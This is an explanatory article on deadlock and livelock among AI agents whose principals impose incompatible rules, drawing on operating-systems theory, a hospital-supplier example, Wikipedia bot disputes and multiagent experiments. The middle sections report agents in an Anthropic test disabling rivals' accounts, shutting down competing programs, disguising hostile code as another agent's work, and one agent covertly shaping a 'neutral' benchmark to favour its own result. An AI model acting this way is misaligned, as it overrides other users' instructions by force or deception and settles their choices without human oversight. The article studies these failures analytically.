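# Deadlock and livelock among AI agents that follow incompatible rules from different principals

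## What deadlock and livelock are, and how incompatible rules cause them

Deadlock and livelock are two ways interdependent parties can stop making progress. In a deadlock, every party waits for another and none can act. In a livelock, the parties keep responding to one another without advancing the work. The word "stall" covers both. Computer scientists have studied the problem since the early decades of operating systems, where programs compete for the same disks and files. It also occurs in warehouses, where robots block each other's aisles.

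AI agents that act for different people or organisations can stall in the same two ways, even when nothing is in short supply and no agent makes a mistake. Suppose a hospital uses software to buy supplies, and a supplier uses software to sell them. Each program can follow its own organisation's rules exactly, and the two sets of rules can still leave no way to complete an order.

### Agents, principals and the rules that bind them

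An agent is a software system, today usually running on a language model, that takes actions for someone, such as placing an order or changing a setting. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, whose rules it must follow. An operator is a principal that deploys an agent and writes its standing rules. For example, a hospital that sets up a purchasing agent is its operator. A ward manager who asks the agent for two hundred boxes of gloves is also a principal, but she works within the hospital's rules.

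A single agent therefore often has several principals, and developers of language models have published rules for that case. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, from developers who build applications on its models, and from users, and that these instructions can conflict. Every instruction has an authority level, and the model should follow the higher one, an arrangement OpenAI calls the chain of command. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version keeps an updated chain of command in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications inside them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI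 Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

A chain of command of this sort settles conflicts within one agent, but not between two agents with separate operators. The hospital's agent ranks the hospital's rules highly and gives no authority to the supplier's, and vice versa. So the two agents can reach incompatible conclusions about a shared order even if each applies its own chain perfectly.

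Some rules are hard constraints, which the agent may not break or trade away, and others are preferences, which it may trade. A purchasing agent that prefers delivery on Tuesday can accept Thursday in return for a lower price. If the same agent has a hard constraint against paying for uninspected goods, it may not pay for them at any discount. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. Its scheme differs in that a hospital's payment rule would be an ordinary developer instruction, even though the rule is fixed for the agent and everyone who deals with it because only the hospital can lift it. A hard constraint is legitimate if its principal has the authority to impose it, as a hospital has over its own payments but not over a supplier's payroll.

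### Deadlock and Coffman's four conditions

The standard account of deadlock comes from operating systems. In *System Deadlocks* (1971), Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani describe a program that needs a file on a disk and must pause until the disk is free. A second program controls the only channel to that disk and is waiting for the first to finish updating a shared file. Neither program can continue, even though the machine has enough resources for both.

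Coffman and colleagues observed that a deadlock of this kind arises only when four conditions hold at the same time. They illustrate deadlock with a traffic jam around a square, with a car at each corner and each driver wanting to move to the next corner.

1. Mutual exclusion: each party needs exclusive control of what it uses. Two cars cannot occupy the same stretch of road.
2. Hold and wait: each party keeps what it has while it waits for more. A car cannot leave its own stretch until the next one is free.
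3. No preemption: nobody can take a resource from a party that is still using it. No crane is at hand to lift a car out of the jam.
4. Circular wait: the parties form a ring in which each wants something that the next one holds. The car at every corner waits for the car at the following corner, all the way round.

If any of the four conditions fails, there is no deadlock. With a crane, the other three would cause only a delay. Coffman and colleagues also pointed out that deadlock is a logical problem, so it can occur wherever some things act as tasks and others as resources. Course notes from the University of Virginia state the conditions for "agents" in general and add that mutual exclusion and preemption have a broader meaning here than programmers usually give them. For AI agents, the resource may be a payment or a signed approval.

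A deadlock can become certain before either task has to wait. Coffman and colleagues show this with a chart, due to Edsger Dijkstra, that plots the progress of two tasks, one on each axis. Tasks cannot undo their work, so the line that traces their joint progress never turns back. Once each task has taken one of two resources and will later need the other, the line has entered a region with no exit, although both tasks may still be running normally. The line avoids that region if one task takes both resources and gives them back before the other claims either.

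### Livelock

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) gives a warehouse example of livelock. Two storage machines head for the same shelf. Each detects a possible collision and backs away to let the other pass, then both return and do the same again. They keep moving but neither gets through, like two polite people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side.

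Müller distinguishes livelock from oscillation, in which a pattern of movement or decisions recurs. An oscillation that holds up the work is a livelock, but livelock can also occur without oscillation, as when robots endlessly dodge one another into new positions and never return to an old one. Repairs can oscillate too. A controller may break a deadlock by reversing which robot waits for which, but the reversal may cause a second deadlock, and fixing that one restores the original arrangement. A supervisor who checks only whether the robots are moving will not detect these problems.

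### Safety and liveness

The distinction between safety and liveness in computer science explains why agents can obey every rule and still make no progress. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties one might prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, illustrates both with traffic lights. Lights that are green in both directions at once violate a safety property, while a light that stays red for ever violates a liveness property.

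"Safety" here is a technical term that covers more than preventing harm. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, count first-come-first-served as a safety property because it forbids serving a later request before an earlier one. They also define safety and liveness exactly, modeling a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such runs.

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has some finite opening part after which no continuation can bring it back into P. The forbidden thing has happened at an identifiable point, and it is past remedy.
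- P is a liveness property if every finite opening part, whatever has happened in it, has at least one continuation that lies in P. It is never too late for the required thing to happen.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property, which prohibits something, and a liveness property, which requires progress. In "the order arrives, and nobody pays before inspection", the first clause is the liveness property and the second is the safety property.

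A program that does nothing can satisfy any number of prohibitions. Mutual exclusion, for example, allows only one process at a time into a stretch of code called the critical section. Lamport, in *Session 9 Liveness*, notes that an algorithm trivially meets this condition if no process ever enters the section. The newsletter Computer Things says more generally that a system that just sits there satisfies all safety properties and never does anything good. Yu and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Distributed motion coordination for multi-robot systems under LTL specifications*, study robots that share a workspace while each has its own formally specified task. They guarantee that the robots never collide, partly through an emergency brake. The brake can prevent a collision in any situation, but it cannot get a robot to its destination. Yu and Dimarogonas also note that a common family of fast, reactive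 steering methods is prone to deadlock.

The same holds for AI agents to the extent that their hard constraints are prohibitions, and many are. OpenAI describes its hard rules as "mostly prohibitive". Two agents in a transaction can each comply with all such rules by staying idle. An evaluation that counts only broken rules would give this stalled pair a perfect score.

Deadlines are an exception. Requiring that something happen eventually is a liveness property, but Lamport points out that requiring it to happen within a fixed time is a safety property, since an observer can tell when the time has run out. One example is a rule that a company may keep records for at most thirty days. If the agent has to act to delete the records, an idle agent breaks the rule on day thirty-one.

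An observer can detect a safety failure from a finite record of events, but not a liveness failure, because the missing event might still come next. The driver at the red light can't tell whether the light is broken or merely slow. Lamport explains that someone who knows which algorithm produced the events may be able to infer that the awaited state will never come, but that the events alone are not enough to establish this. Similarly, a hospital clerk who sees an order pending for three days needs to know the rules of both agents to know that the order will never move.

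The term "deadlock freedom" has two meanings. Alpern and Schneider list it among the safety properties, where the forbidden event is deadlock itself. A system can be free of deadlock in this narrow sense and still livelock. In work on mutual exclusion, the term often means the stronger condition that whenever some process is trying to enter the critical section, some process eventually enters. Lamport calls the usual name confusing because the condition also excludes livelock. Even this stronger condition permits starvation, in which one process waits forever while others enter and leave, though the system as a whole is not stalled.

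### Contention for a resource and conflict of rules

Most of the research on stalls concerns contention, in which several parties want the same thing at the same time. *DPBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on a version of the dining philosophers, a puzzle in which philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on the same side at once, nobody can eat. When the agents acted simultaneously, groups of five deadlocked in 90% of runs and groups of ten in 10%, probably because all ten must make the same choice to deadlock the larger group. Letting the agents exchange one round of messages just before they committed to an action brought no statistically detectable improvement. Taking turns helped far more, and four of the six agents tested had no deadlocks when one philosopher acted at a time.

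Contention can also spoil a result without stopping any agent. *CoAgent* (2026) describes two agents working on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by the same software. Neither agent reasoned wrongly, but their reads and writes interleaved and left the cluster in a state that could not have resulted if either agent had finished before the other began.

In both cases the parties' goals are compatible and the problem is timing. Some order of steps lets everyone finish, as on Dijkstra's chart. The problem ends once someone releases what the others need, as when one driver reverses or one philosopher puts down a fork. The release may cause delay or lose work, but it breaks no rule.

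When agents deadlock because their rules conflict, each agent's own hard constraint forbids the step that would free the other. Waiting does not change the rules, so a retry is refused for the same reason. Taking turns also fails, because whichever agent goes first has no permitted move. Designers of concurrent programs often add a fairness requirement, which in its weak form means, in Lamport's rough description, that a process must keep taking steps if it can. This does not resolve the deadlock, because neither agent can take a step.

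Two agents with incompatible rules can get stuck even when they understand each other completely and each knows exactly what the other is waiting for. This differs from the communication deadlocks Müller describes, in which a process halts because information has not reached it, as when a warehouse worker waits for an instruction that went astray. Resending the instruction ends that wait. A rough test is to imagine the agents acting one at a time, with perfect communication and no time limit. If competent agents would still make no progress, their rules are the cause.

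Ending the stall also has different consequences when rules conflict. Coffman and colleagues weigh the forcible removal of a resource by the loss it causes, which is small for a processor whose state the system can save and very large where a task would lose its progress. In a conflict of rules, ending the stall breaches somebody's constraint, and the agent has no authority to decide that its principal will bear that breach.

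### A hospital's agent and a supplier's agent

A hospital deploys a purchasing agent, which orders, receives and pays for supplies. A supplier deploys a sales agent, which takes orders and ships goods. Each company operates its own agent and has no authority over the other's. The companies share a system that records every delivery, and one setting determines how many days the system keeps each record before deleting it. Every rule in the table is a hard constraint.

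| Version | Supplier's rule | Hospital's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Keep delivery records for at least 14 days | Keep delivery records for at most 30 days |
| B | Ship only after payment | Pay only after inspecting the goods |
| C | Keep delivery records for at least 90 days | Keep delivery records for at most 30 days |

In version C both agents can change the setting.

Version A can be solved because any retention period from 14 to 30 days satisfies both rules. The jointly permitted set is the set of outcomes that break no principal's hard constraints, and here it contains seventeen whole numbers of days. The agents might still stall. If the supplier's agent keeps proposing 60 days and the hospital's agent keeps proposing 7, each will rightly reject the other's figure every time. The fault would then lie in how the agents search, since their rules allow many solutions.

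Version B is a circular wait because shipping requires payment, payment requires inspection, and inspection requires goods that the supplier has not yet shipped. Neither company wrote the last requirement as a rule, but goods can't be inspected before they arrive. All four of Coffman's conditions hold: only one company at a time can hold the goods, and likewise the money; each company keeps what it has while it waits; neither agent can seize what the other has; and the dependencies form a ring. Both rules are safety properties because they only forbid one event from happening before another. The agents can satisfy both rules together, but only if nobody ships and nobody pays, so the order never arrives even though both agents comply fully.

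Version C can become an endless exchange of resets because no number is both at least 90 and at most 30, and each agent's correct response to the other's value is to write its own back. The supplier's agent finds the setting at 30 and changes it to 90, the hospital's agent finds it at 90 and changes it to 30, and every change succeeds. Alpern and Schneider's proofs include a similar abstract case, in which some runs end by repeating one state forever and others end by repeating a different state forever. Either ending is still possible from any starting point, so each is a liveness property, but no run can have both. If the states are "the setting is 90" and "the setting is 30", each agent can always bring about its own ending if the other stops.

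Doing nothing keeps both agents compliant in version B but not in version C, because the setting always has some value, and any value is wrong for at least one of the companies. The exchange can also do damage. If the system runs its deletions while the setting is 30, it erases records that the supplier must keep for up to sixty more days, and the next reset to 90 does not restore them.

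## Recognising a stall: what has been observed when agents' instructions conflict

A stall rarely produces an error message. Each agent's log shows correct steps, and people notice the stall only when they compare the logs or look at the work itself. A stall has four signs, and the hospital's agent and the supplier's agent could show any of them.

- Mutual waiting: nothing happens, and each side's last entry names something the other must do first. In version B, the supplier's log shows an order awaiting payment and the hospital's log shows a payment awaiting inspection.
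- Undoing each other's work: every step succeeds, but the result keeps returning to an earlier state. In version C, the retention setting moves from 30 to 90 and back.
- Endless polite exchange: messages continue, each a reasonable reply to the last, and no decision follows. Version A looks like this if the agents go on trading offers of 60 days and 7 days.
- Escalating retaliation: the agents turn from the task to each other. The supplier's agent might remove the hospital's agent's permission to change the setting, and the hospital's agent might find a way to do the same in return.

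Mutual waiting is a deadlock, and the other three are forms of livelock. One pattern can lead to another, since agents that keep finding their work undone may start to retaliate.

### Work left waiting

Mutual waiting is the least documented of the four, perhaps because a deadlock leaves little to observe. Language-model agents do deadlock in the dining-philosophers benchmark, but there they compete for forks and have no conflicting rules. The nearest case from realistic work is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports experiments with groups of the company's Claude models.

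In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. They shared a forum and a code repository, and they proposed changes to the common code through pull requests, which have no effect until somebody merges them. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, and few of these closed. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of what they proposed, although Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked heavily on shared files and still merged most of its changes.

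Hundreds of finished but unmerged changes look much like a deadlock from outside, but Anthropic does not describe a ring of agents each waiting for the next. An abandoned proposal is also easier to rescue than a deadlocked one, because any agent could have picked it up again and reconciled it with the rest without breaking a rule. In version B of the hospital's order, neither agent can do this.

A busy system can get as little done as an idle one. Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

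### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic based its most direct test of conflicting instructions on behaviour it had seen in real deployment. In each episode, three instances of one model each had to migrate the same Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) to a different programming language. Each instance worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the backend sat on a fourth machine. None of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*, quoting Business Insider, lists six models, two each from the Mythos (Preview and 5), Opus (4.6 and 4.8) and Sonnet (4.6 and 5) lines.

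The agents could not carry out all three instructions, because the shared backend could not end up in three languages. In this respect their situation matched version C, where every value of the setting is wrong for somebody.

Anthropic describes the result as a turf war and saw it with every model. The agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction, and used increasingly aggressive methods to protect their own versions and sabotage the others'. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that automatically shut down competing ones, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work.

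Undoing another agent's work can turn into retaliation. An agent that finds its work gone can conclude either that someone else has a different instruction or that someone is attacking. If it concludes that it is being attacked, defending its work seems like part of the assignment, and its defences look like an attack to the next agent. Anthropic found that the agents that broke out of the cycle were those that recognised the others as following conflicting instructions.

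Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. The last column of the table shows what each outcome means for the three users whose instructions conflicted.

| Outcome | What the agents did | What happens to the users' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | One user's instruction prevails, without the consent of the other two |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on | One user's instruction prevails by default |
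| Truce | All agents agreed to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way | It depends on the terms: a person may decide, or the agents may choose a winner |
| Not settled | None of these within four hours | No instruction is securely carried out |

The models differed widely in how their conflicts ended and how long they lasted. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its runs in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle at all. According to Business Insider's report, as Slashdot quotes it, these two models settled about 60% of their runs by force. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, whereas Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved when time ran out after four hours. Those episodes might have settled if they had been given longer.

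In many of the truces, the agents behaved much as one would hope. They removed their hostile code and left messages in the project's files, where they apologised for the sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

The final outcome does not always show how much damage the agents did along the way, though. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout, and a truce followed. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better, and that they can take forceful action sooner. One Mythos Preview agent reasoned that cutting off the others' access might harm real colleagues, but asked itself whether that was worse than an endless contest that left the live system unusable. In version C, the supplier could permanently lose records even if the hospital's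 agent won only briefly before a truce.

### The performance contests

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the conflict by agreeing to compare how well the application performed in each programming language and let the winner keep the codebase. The agent whose user had asked for Rust proposed an objective, measurable test. It wrote in its reasoning that Rust would probably win and that the idea was self-serving but still principled. While looking for measures that would seem neutral to the others yet favour Rust, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully, and gave up what their users had asked for.

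This ended the livelock. The backend stopped changing, and nobody had to lock anybody out. But two users didn't get the language they asked for, because their agents had accepted a test that a rival had designed with the result in mind. Those users might have been happy with a faster application, but they might also have had reasons for their choice that no speed test measures, such as having staff who can maintain Go but not Rust. In the episodes Anthropic describes, the agents settled the choice of language among themselves.

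An instruction such as "migrate this to Go" leaves unclear whether Go is a preference or a hard constraint. An agent that cannot tell which it is may concede something its principal requires. Suppose the supplier's agent and the hospital's agent agreed to settle version C by testing which retention period made the shared system run faster. The shorter period would probably win, and the supplier would lack records that its rules require it to keep.

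Under Anthropic's definition, a contest that all the agents accept would count as a truce. The 98% figure for Mythos 5 therefore measures how often the agents stopped fighting by agreement, not how often users kept what they had asked for or how often a person made the choice.

The experiment has other limits as evidence about real organisations. All six models come from one company, and the three agents in each episode were copies of the same model. Anthropic found elsewhere that copies tend to act alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. This similarity could bias the results in either direction. Copies may escalate together because each draws the same hostile conclusion, or they may reach a truce more easily because each finds the same argument persuasive.

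The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to shut one another out. A supplier would rarely give a customer's agent that kind of access, so companies' agents might retaliate in milder ways, such as by rejecting every message from the other side.

The largest difference is probably in the instructions themselves. Anthropic gave its agents conflicting tasks, and a task is easy to withdraw. The hospital's rule against paying for uninspected goods is a standing policy that applies to every order, so it would still be in force after a truce. Agents may behave differently when two such policies conflict than they do over a one-off programming job, but the experiment did not test this.

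### A conversation that lasted nine days

Agents can also stall while remaining friendly. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers probed AI agents for weaknesses. The agents had their own email accounts and took part in group chats on Discord. Each agent had an owner who administered it. Other people could write to the agents but not administer them.

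One of these outsiders tried four times to draw the agents into a loop. In the first attempt, the outsider asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. In the second, the outsider gave Ash a check that altered the file it was monitoring. Ash handed this job to two background programs, neither of which had a stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. In the third, Ash exchanged notes with another agent, Flux, which mistook its own messages for those of a twin but corrected the mistake in about six minutes.

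The fourth attempt succeeded. The outsider told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with an opinion and a further question, so every reply called for another. The conversation went on for at least nine days, and the owner eventually intervened. It used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. That is fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so a spending limit might never have caught it.

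Ash and Flux obeyed the same instruction and had no conflicting rules. They also produced a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for. The case shows what an endless polite exchange looks like and how long one can last, but it is not evidence that incompatible policies cause such exchanges. If the hospital's agent and the supplier's agent spent nine days trading offers that neither could accept, the log would look similar, but the remedy would be different. A stopping condition would have solved the problem between Ash and Flux. It would also end the trading of offers, but the hospital and the supplier would still not have agreed on a retention period.

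An agent may keep replying after it announces that a conversation is over. In another case from the exercise, a researcher made ever larger demands of Ash, and Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It then answered the next person who addressed it, because it could not block incoming messages or stop its own replies.

Shapira and colleagues designed the four attempts after a false alarm. Two agents had seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The exchange looked like a livelock, but the user was keeping it going and could have stopped at any time.

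### Two booksellers and a runaway price

Much simpler programs got into loops long before language models existed. In the spring of 2011, a member of a biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, and found two new copies on sale for well over a million dollars each. Eisen (2011) describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he watched the listings daily and worked out the rules that set the prices.

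The two sellers were profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen supposed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and would have to buy a copy if a customer ordered one, and that it therefore asked for more than the going price and relied on its better customer ratings.

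Each rule is reasonable alone, and their combined effect follows from a line of arithmetic. Let *b* be bordeebook's price at the start of a round. Then profnath moves to 0.9983*b*, and bordeebook responds with

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b* ≈ 1.2684*b*.

Each round therefore raised the price by about 26.8%, so the price doubled roughly every three rounds. At that rate, a book listed at $100 would pass a million dollars after 39 rounds.

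The recorded prices support this. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the two opening prices as $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, and the second is 1.270589 times the first. Two rounds of growth at 26.8% take $2,198,177.95 to within a dollar of $3,536,675.57, which Eisen saw at the end of the next day. With the smaller multiplier, the two prices would have been about $4,740 apart, at nearly $2.8 million, just before the last of those rises. This is consistent with Eisen's note that they were then within $5,000 of each other. Eight more rounds give a price within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93.

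The price had to keep changing because no pair of prices above zero satisfied both rules. To satisfy both, bordeebook's price would have had to equal 1.2684 times itself, which is possible only at zero. The rules were as incompatible as those in version C, but the retention setting in that version swings between two values, whereas the book's price never returned to an earlier value. A monitor that looked for repeated states would therefore have missed the problem.

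The price in such a loop grows if the product of the multipliers is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. Because profnath undercut by so little, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would have made the price climb. Neither program had an upper limit that would have stopped it.

The price peaked on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. Then bordeebook's price dropped to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's. Bordeebook's program was evidently still following the same rule, so a change by one seller was enough to bring both prices down.

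### Wikipedia's bots and the argument over what counts as conflict

Wikipedia provides a much larger record, though it has to be read with care. Volunteers there run bots, which are programs that make routine edits such as fixing links. Sometimes one bot reverts another's edit by restoring an earlier version of the page.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, traced these reverts through 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the ten years, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. Reverts between bots were slower than those between people, typically coming about a month apart, and were more often mutual. The researchers concluded that bots built to help could end up in continuous disagreement, sometimes for years. They suggested that this happened because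 individual editors created the bots without a formal way to coordinate with other owners.

Tsvetkova and colleagues also cautioned that bots edit far more than people do, and that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of human edits. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions, a job that Wikidata, a central database, began to take over in 2013. They believed that the conflict they had observed no longer occurred.

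Geiger and Halfaker published a rebuttal the same year, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017). They collected reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016 and examined what the bots were doing. In their opening example, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks in March 2013. Addbot was removing old links that Wikidata had made redundant. The Wikipedia communities had approved the clean-up in advance, and Addbot finished it without major objections, so the high number of reverts was not a sign of conflict.

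Other reverts happen because an editor undoes a change of title. When an editor renames an article, a bot redirects the old links to the new title. If another editor later restores the first title, a second bot redirects the links again. This returns the page to its earlier state, so it counts as a revert. Both bots worked as intended, and any disagreement was between the two editors. Link maintenance of these kinds accounted for 95.8% of the reverts between bots on articles.

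Geiger and Halfaker found 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another on articles. In 93.9% of them, the reverted bot never reverted back. Half of all the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. Their best estimate was that about 0.5% were real conflicts, and their most conservative estimate was at most 4%. To reach the lower figure, they kept only cases where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on the same page, with less than 180 days between an edit and its reversal. They then removed known kinds of routine work, which left 3,007 reverts.

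Their account is the more convincing of the two because they examined the purpose of the edits as well as their number. However, they classified most reverts by the short descriptions that bots attach to their edits, which can be wrong. One malfunctioning bot, for example, described its deletions as rescues. They checked samples of the underlying edits to guard against this, but acknowledged that they had probably missed some conflicts, especially in languages other than English.

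Two of the real conflicts found between Wikipedia bots were livelocks. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a longer form than necessary. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts, before anyone noticed. The developers did not disagree, and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem once somebody raised it. In 2016, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II also reached 41 reverts on one page, but in four days, because CyberBot II had a bug that damaged references and AnomieBOT kept repairing them.

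Mathbot was also involved in the dispute that comes closest to a conflict between two principals' rules. Its lists linked by design to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which direct readers to several articles with similar names. Mathematics editors found these links useful, but Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged them, and other bots removed them as fast as Mathbot put them back. In this case the bots' developers did disagree about what should happen. After two months and some 17,500 words of debate, their communities agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the encyclopedia's own lists and keep separate lists, with the extra links, in the mathematics editors' working area.

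### How common stalls are

There appears to be no reliable published figure for how often deployed agents from different organisations stall one another. Anthropic's percentages describe how conflicts ended in episodes designed to contain one, so they don't measure how often conflicts arise. Developers' own tests add little. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 commentary, Anderson looked at system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests. Apart from some basic multi-agent tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, he found only one multi-agent evaluation in use, a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

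The closest thing to a measured rate comes from Wikipedia, where reverts of one bot by another made up between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits to articles. If about 0.5% of those reverts were real conflicts, roughly 25 to 50 of every million bot edits came from conflict. If the share was 4%, the conservative estimate, the figure would be 200 to 400.

It would be unwise to expect the same rate between companies. Wikipedia's bots need approval for a specific task before they edit articles, any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot, and every edit is public. In all the conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved the problem. The hospital and the supplier have no common body that approves their agents, and neither can read the other's logs.

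## Checking before deployment whether both sets of rules can be obeyed

The hospital and the supplier can compare their rules before either agent places an order. For hard constraints, the comparison is mostly a calculation.

1. Write each principal's hard constraints as exact conditions. Some are conditions on outcomes, such as "the retention period is at least 90 days". Others are conditions on the order of actions, such as "payment comes after inspection". Leave out preferences, and leave out any rule that its principal has no authority to impose.
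2. Compute the jointly permitted set, which contains whatever satisfies all the conditions at once.
3. If the set is empty, find a minimal unsatisfiable subset. This is a group of conditions that cannot all hold together, but could if any one of them were absent.

The list of conditions also needs the relevant facts, such as the hospital being unable to inspect goods before they arrive, and a definition of finished work. Neither company would think of these as rules. Without that definition, the check finds nothing wrong when both agents sit idle, because idle agents satisfy every prohibition.

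### Versions A and C: ranges of values

In version A, both rules permit any value from 14 to 30 days. When every rule sets a minimum or a maximum for the same number, the values that satisfy all the rules run from the largest minimum to the smallest maximum. The rules are incompatible exactly when the largest minimum is above the smallest maximum. In version C, the largest minimum is 90 and the smallest maximum is 30, so no value works.

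Giving the agents the result is useful even when the check succeeds, because once both agents in version A know the range, either can propose a figure that the other may accept.

The minimal unsatisfiable subset in version C consists of the two retention rules. Suppose the hospital also requires its records to last at least 7 days. The three rules cannot all be obeyed, but the 7-day rule is not part of the subset, because removing it would leave the conflict in place. Whoever resolves the conflict can ignore that rule.

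A simple way to find such a subset is to go through the list once, removing each rule in turn and testing whether the remaining rules can all be obeyed together. If they still conflict, the rule stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The rules left at the end form a minimal subset, and a list of *n* rules takes *n* tests.

A set of rules can contain more than one minimal conflicting subset. If a regulator also limits the hospital to 60 days, the supplier's 90-day rule conflicts with both limits, and raising the hospital's own limit would still leave the conflict with the regulator's. The companies therefore have to repeat the check after each repair.

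Three rules can also conflict when no two of them do. Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, gives an example from the design of a chemical reactor. At least 95% of the raw material must react, impurities must not exceed 2%, and the mixture may spend at most 120 seconds in the reactor. Let *k* be the speed of the reaction, which rises with temperature, and τ the time in seconds that the mixture spends inside. The three rules become

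*k*τ ≥ 3.0,  0.35*k*²τ ≤ 0.02,  τ ≤ 120.

The second expression is 0.35*k* multiplied by *k*τ. Since *k*τ must be at least 3.0, *k* can be at most about 0.019. The first rule then requires τ to be at least 157 seconds, which is 37 seconds over the limit. Any two of the three rules can hold together, so an auditor who compared them in pairs would find no problem. For example, a hotter reactor meets the first and third rules but produces too much impurity. Checking pairs is enough when the rules only set minimums and maximums on a single number, but rules that link several quantities have to be tested all together.

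### Version B: sequences of actions

Version B concerns the order of events, so it needs a different representation. Each company's rule becomes a small state machine, which is a list of situations, called states, and the events that lead from one to the next.

- Supplier: awaiting payment → *pay* → paid → *ship* → shipped (complete)
- Hospital: nothing received → *ship* → goods received → *inspect* → goods inspected → *pay* → paid (complete)

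Each machine can reach its final state on its own. When they are combined, an event that appears in both can happen only when both permit it. There are 3 × 4 = 12 combined states, and the order starts in the one where the supplier awaits payment and the hospital has received nothing. In that state, the supplier's machine permits only *pay* and the hospital's permits only *ship*, so neither event can happen, and *inspect* is not yet possible. The order therefore cannot reach any of the other eleven states, including the one where it is complete.

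This is a small case of a general result in supervisory control theory, which deals with systems such as factories and communication networks. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, survey the theory they founded. A supervisor in their sense is a controller that watches events and can forbid some of them, although it cannot prevent others, such as a machine breakdown. A supervisor is nonblocking if every sequence of events that can occur under it can still continue to a completed task. Ramadge and Wonham show that two supervisors can each be nonblocking alone and yet block when they run together. This happens unless their completed sequences satisfy the nonconflicting condition:

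closure(L₁ ∩ L₂) = closure(L₁) ∩ closure(L₂)

- L₁ is the set of event sequences that count as completed tasks under the first supervisor, and L₂ is the same for the second.
- ∩ means "in both sets", so L₁ ∩ L₂ contains the sequences that complete the task under both supervisors.
- closure(L) contains every sequence in L and every opening part of one, including the empty sequence, in which nothing has happened yet.

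The right-hand side contains every partial history that each supervisor, on its own, could still complete. The left-hand side contains only the partial histories that can be completed in a way both supervisors allow. If the two sides differ, the system can reach a point where each supervisor has a way to finish but they have none in common.

In version B, L₁ requires *pay* before *ship* and L₂ requires *ship* before *pay*. No sequence is in both, so the left-hand side is empty. The right-hand side contains the empty sequence, because either company could complete an order from the start if the other had no rules. The two sides differ only by that sequence, so the agents are stuck before the first event.

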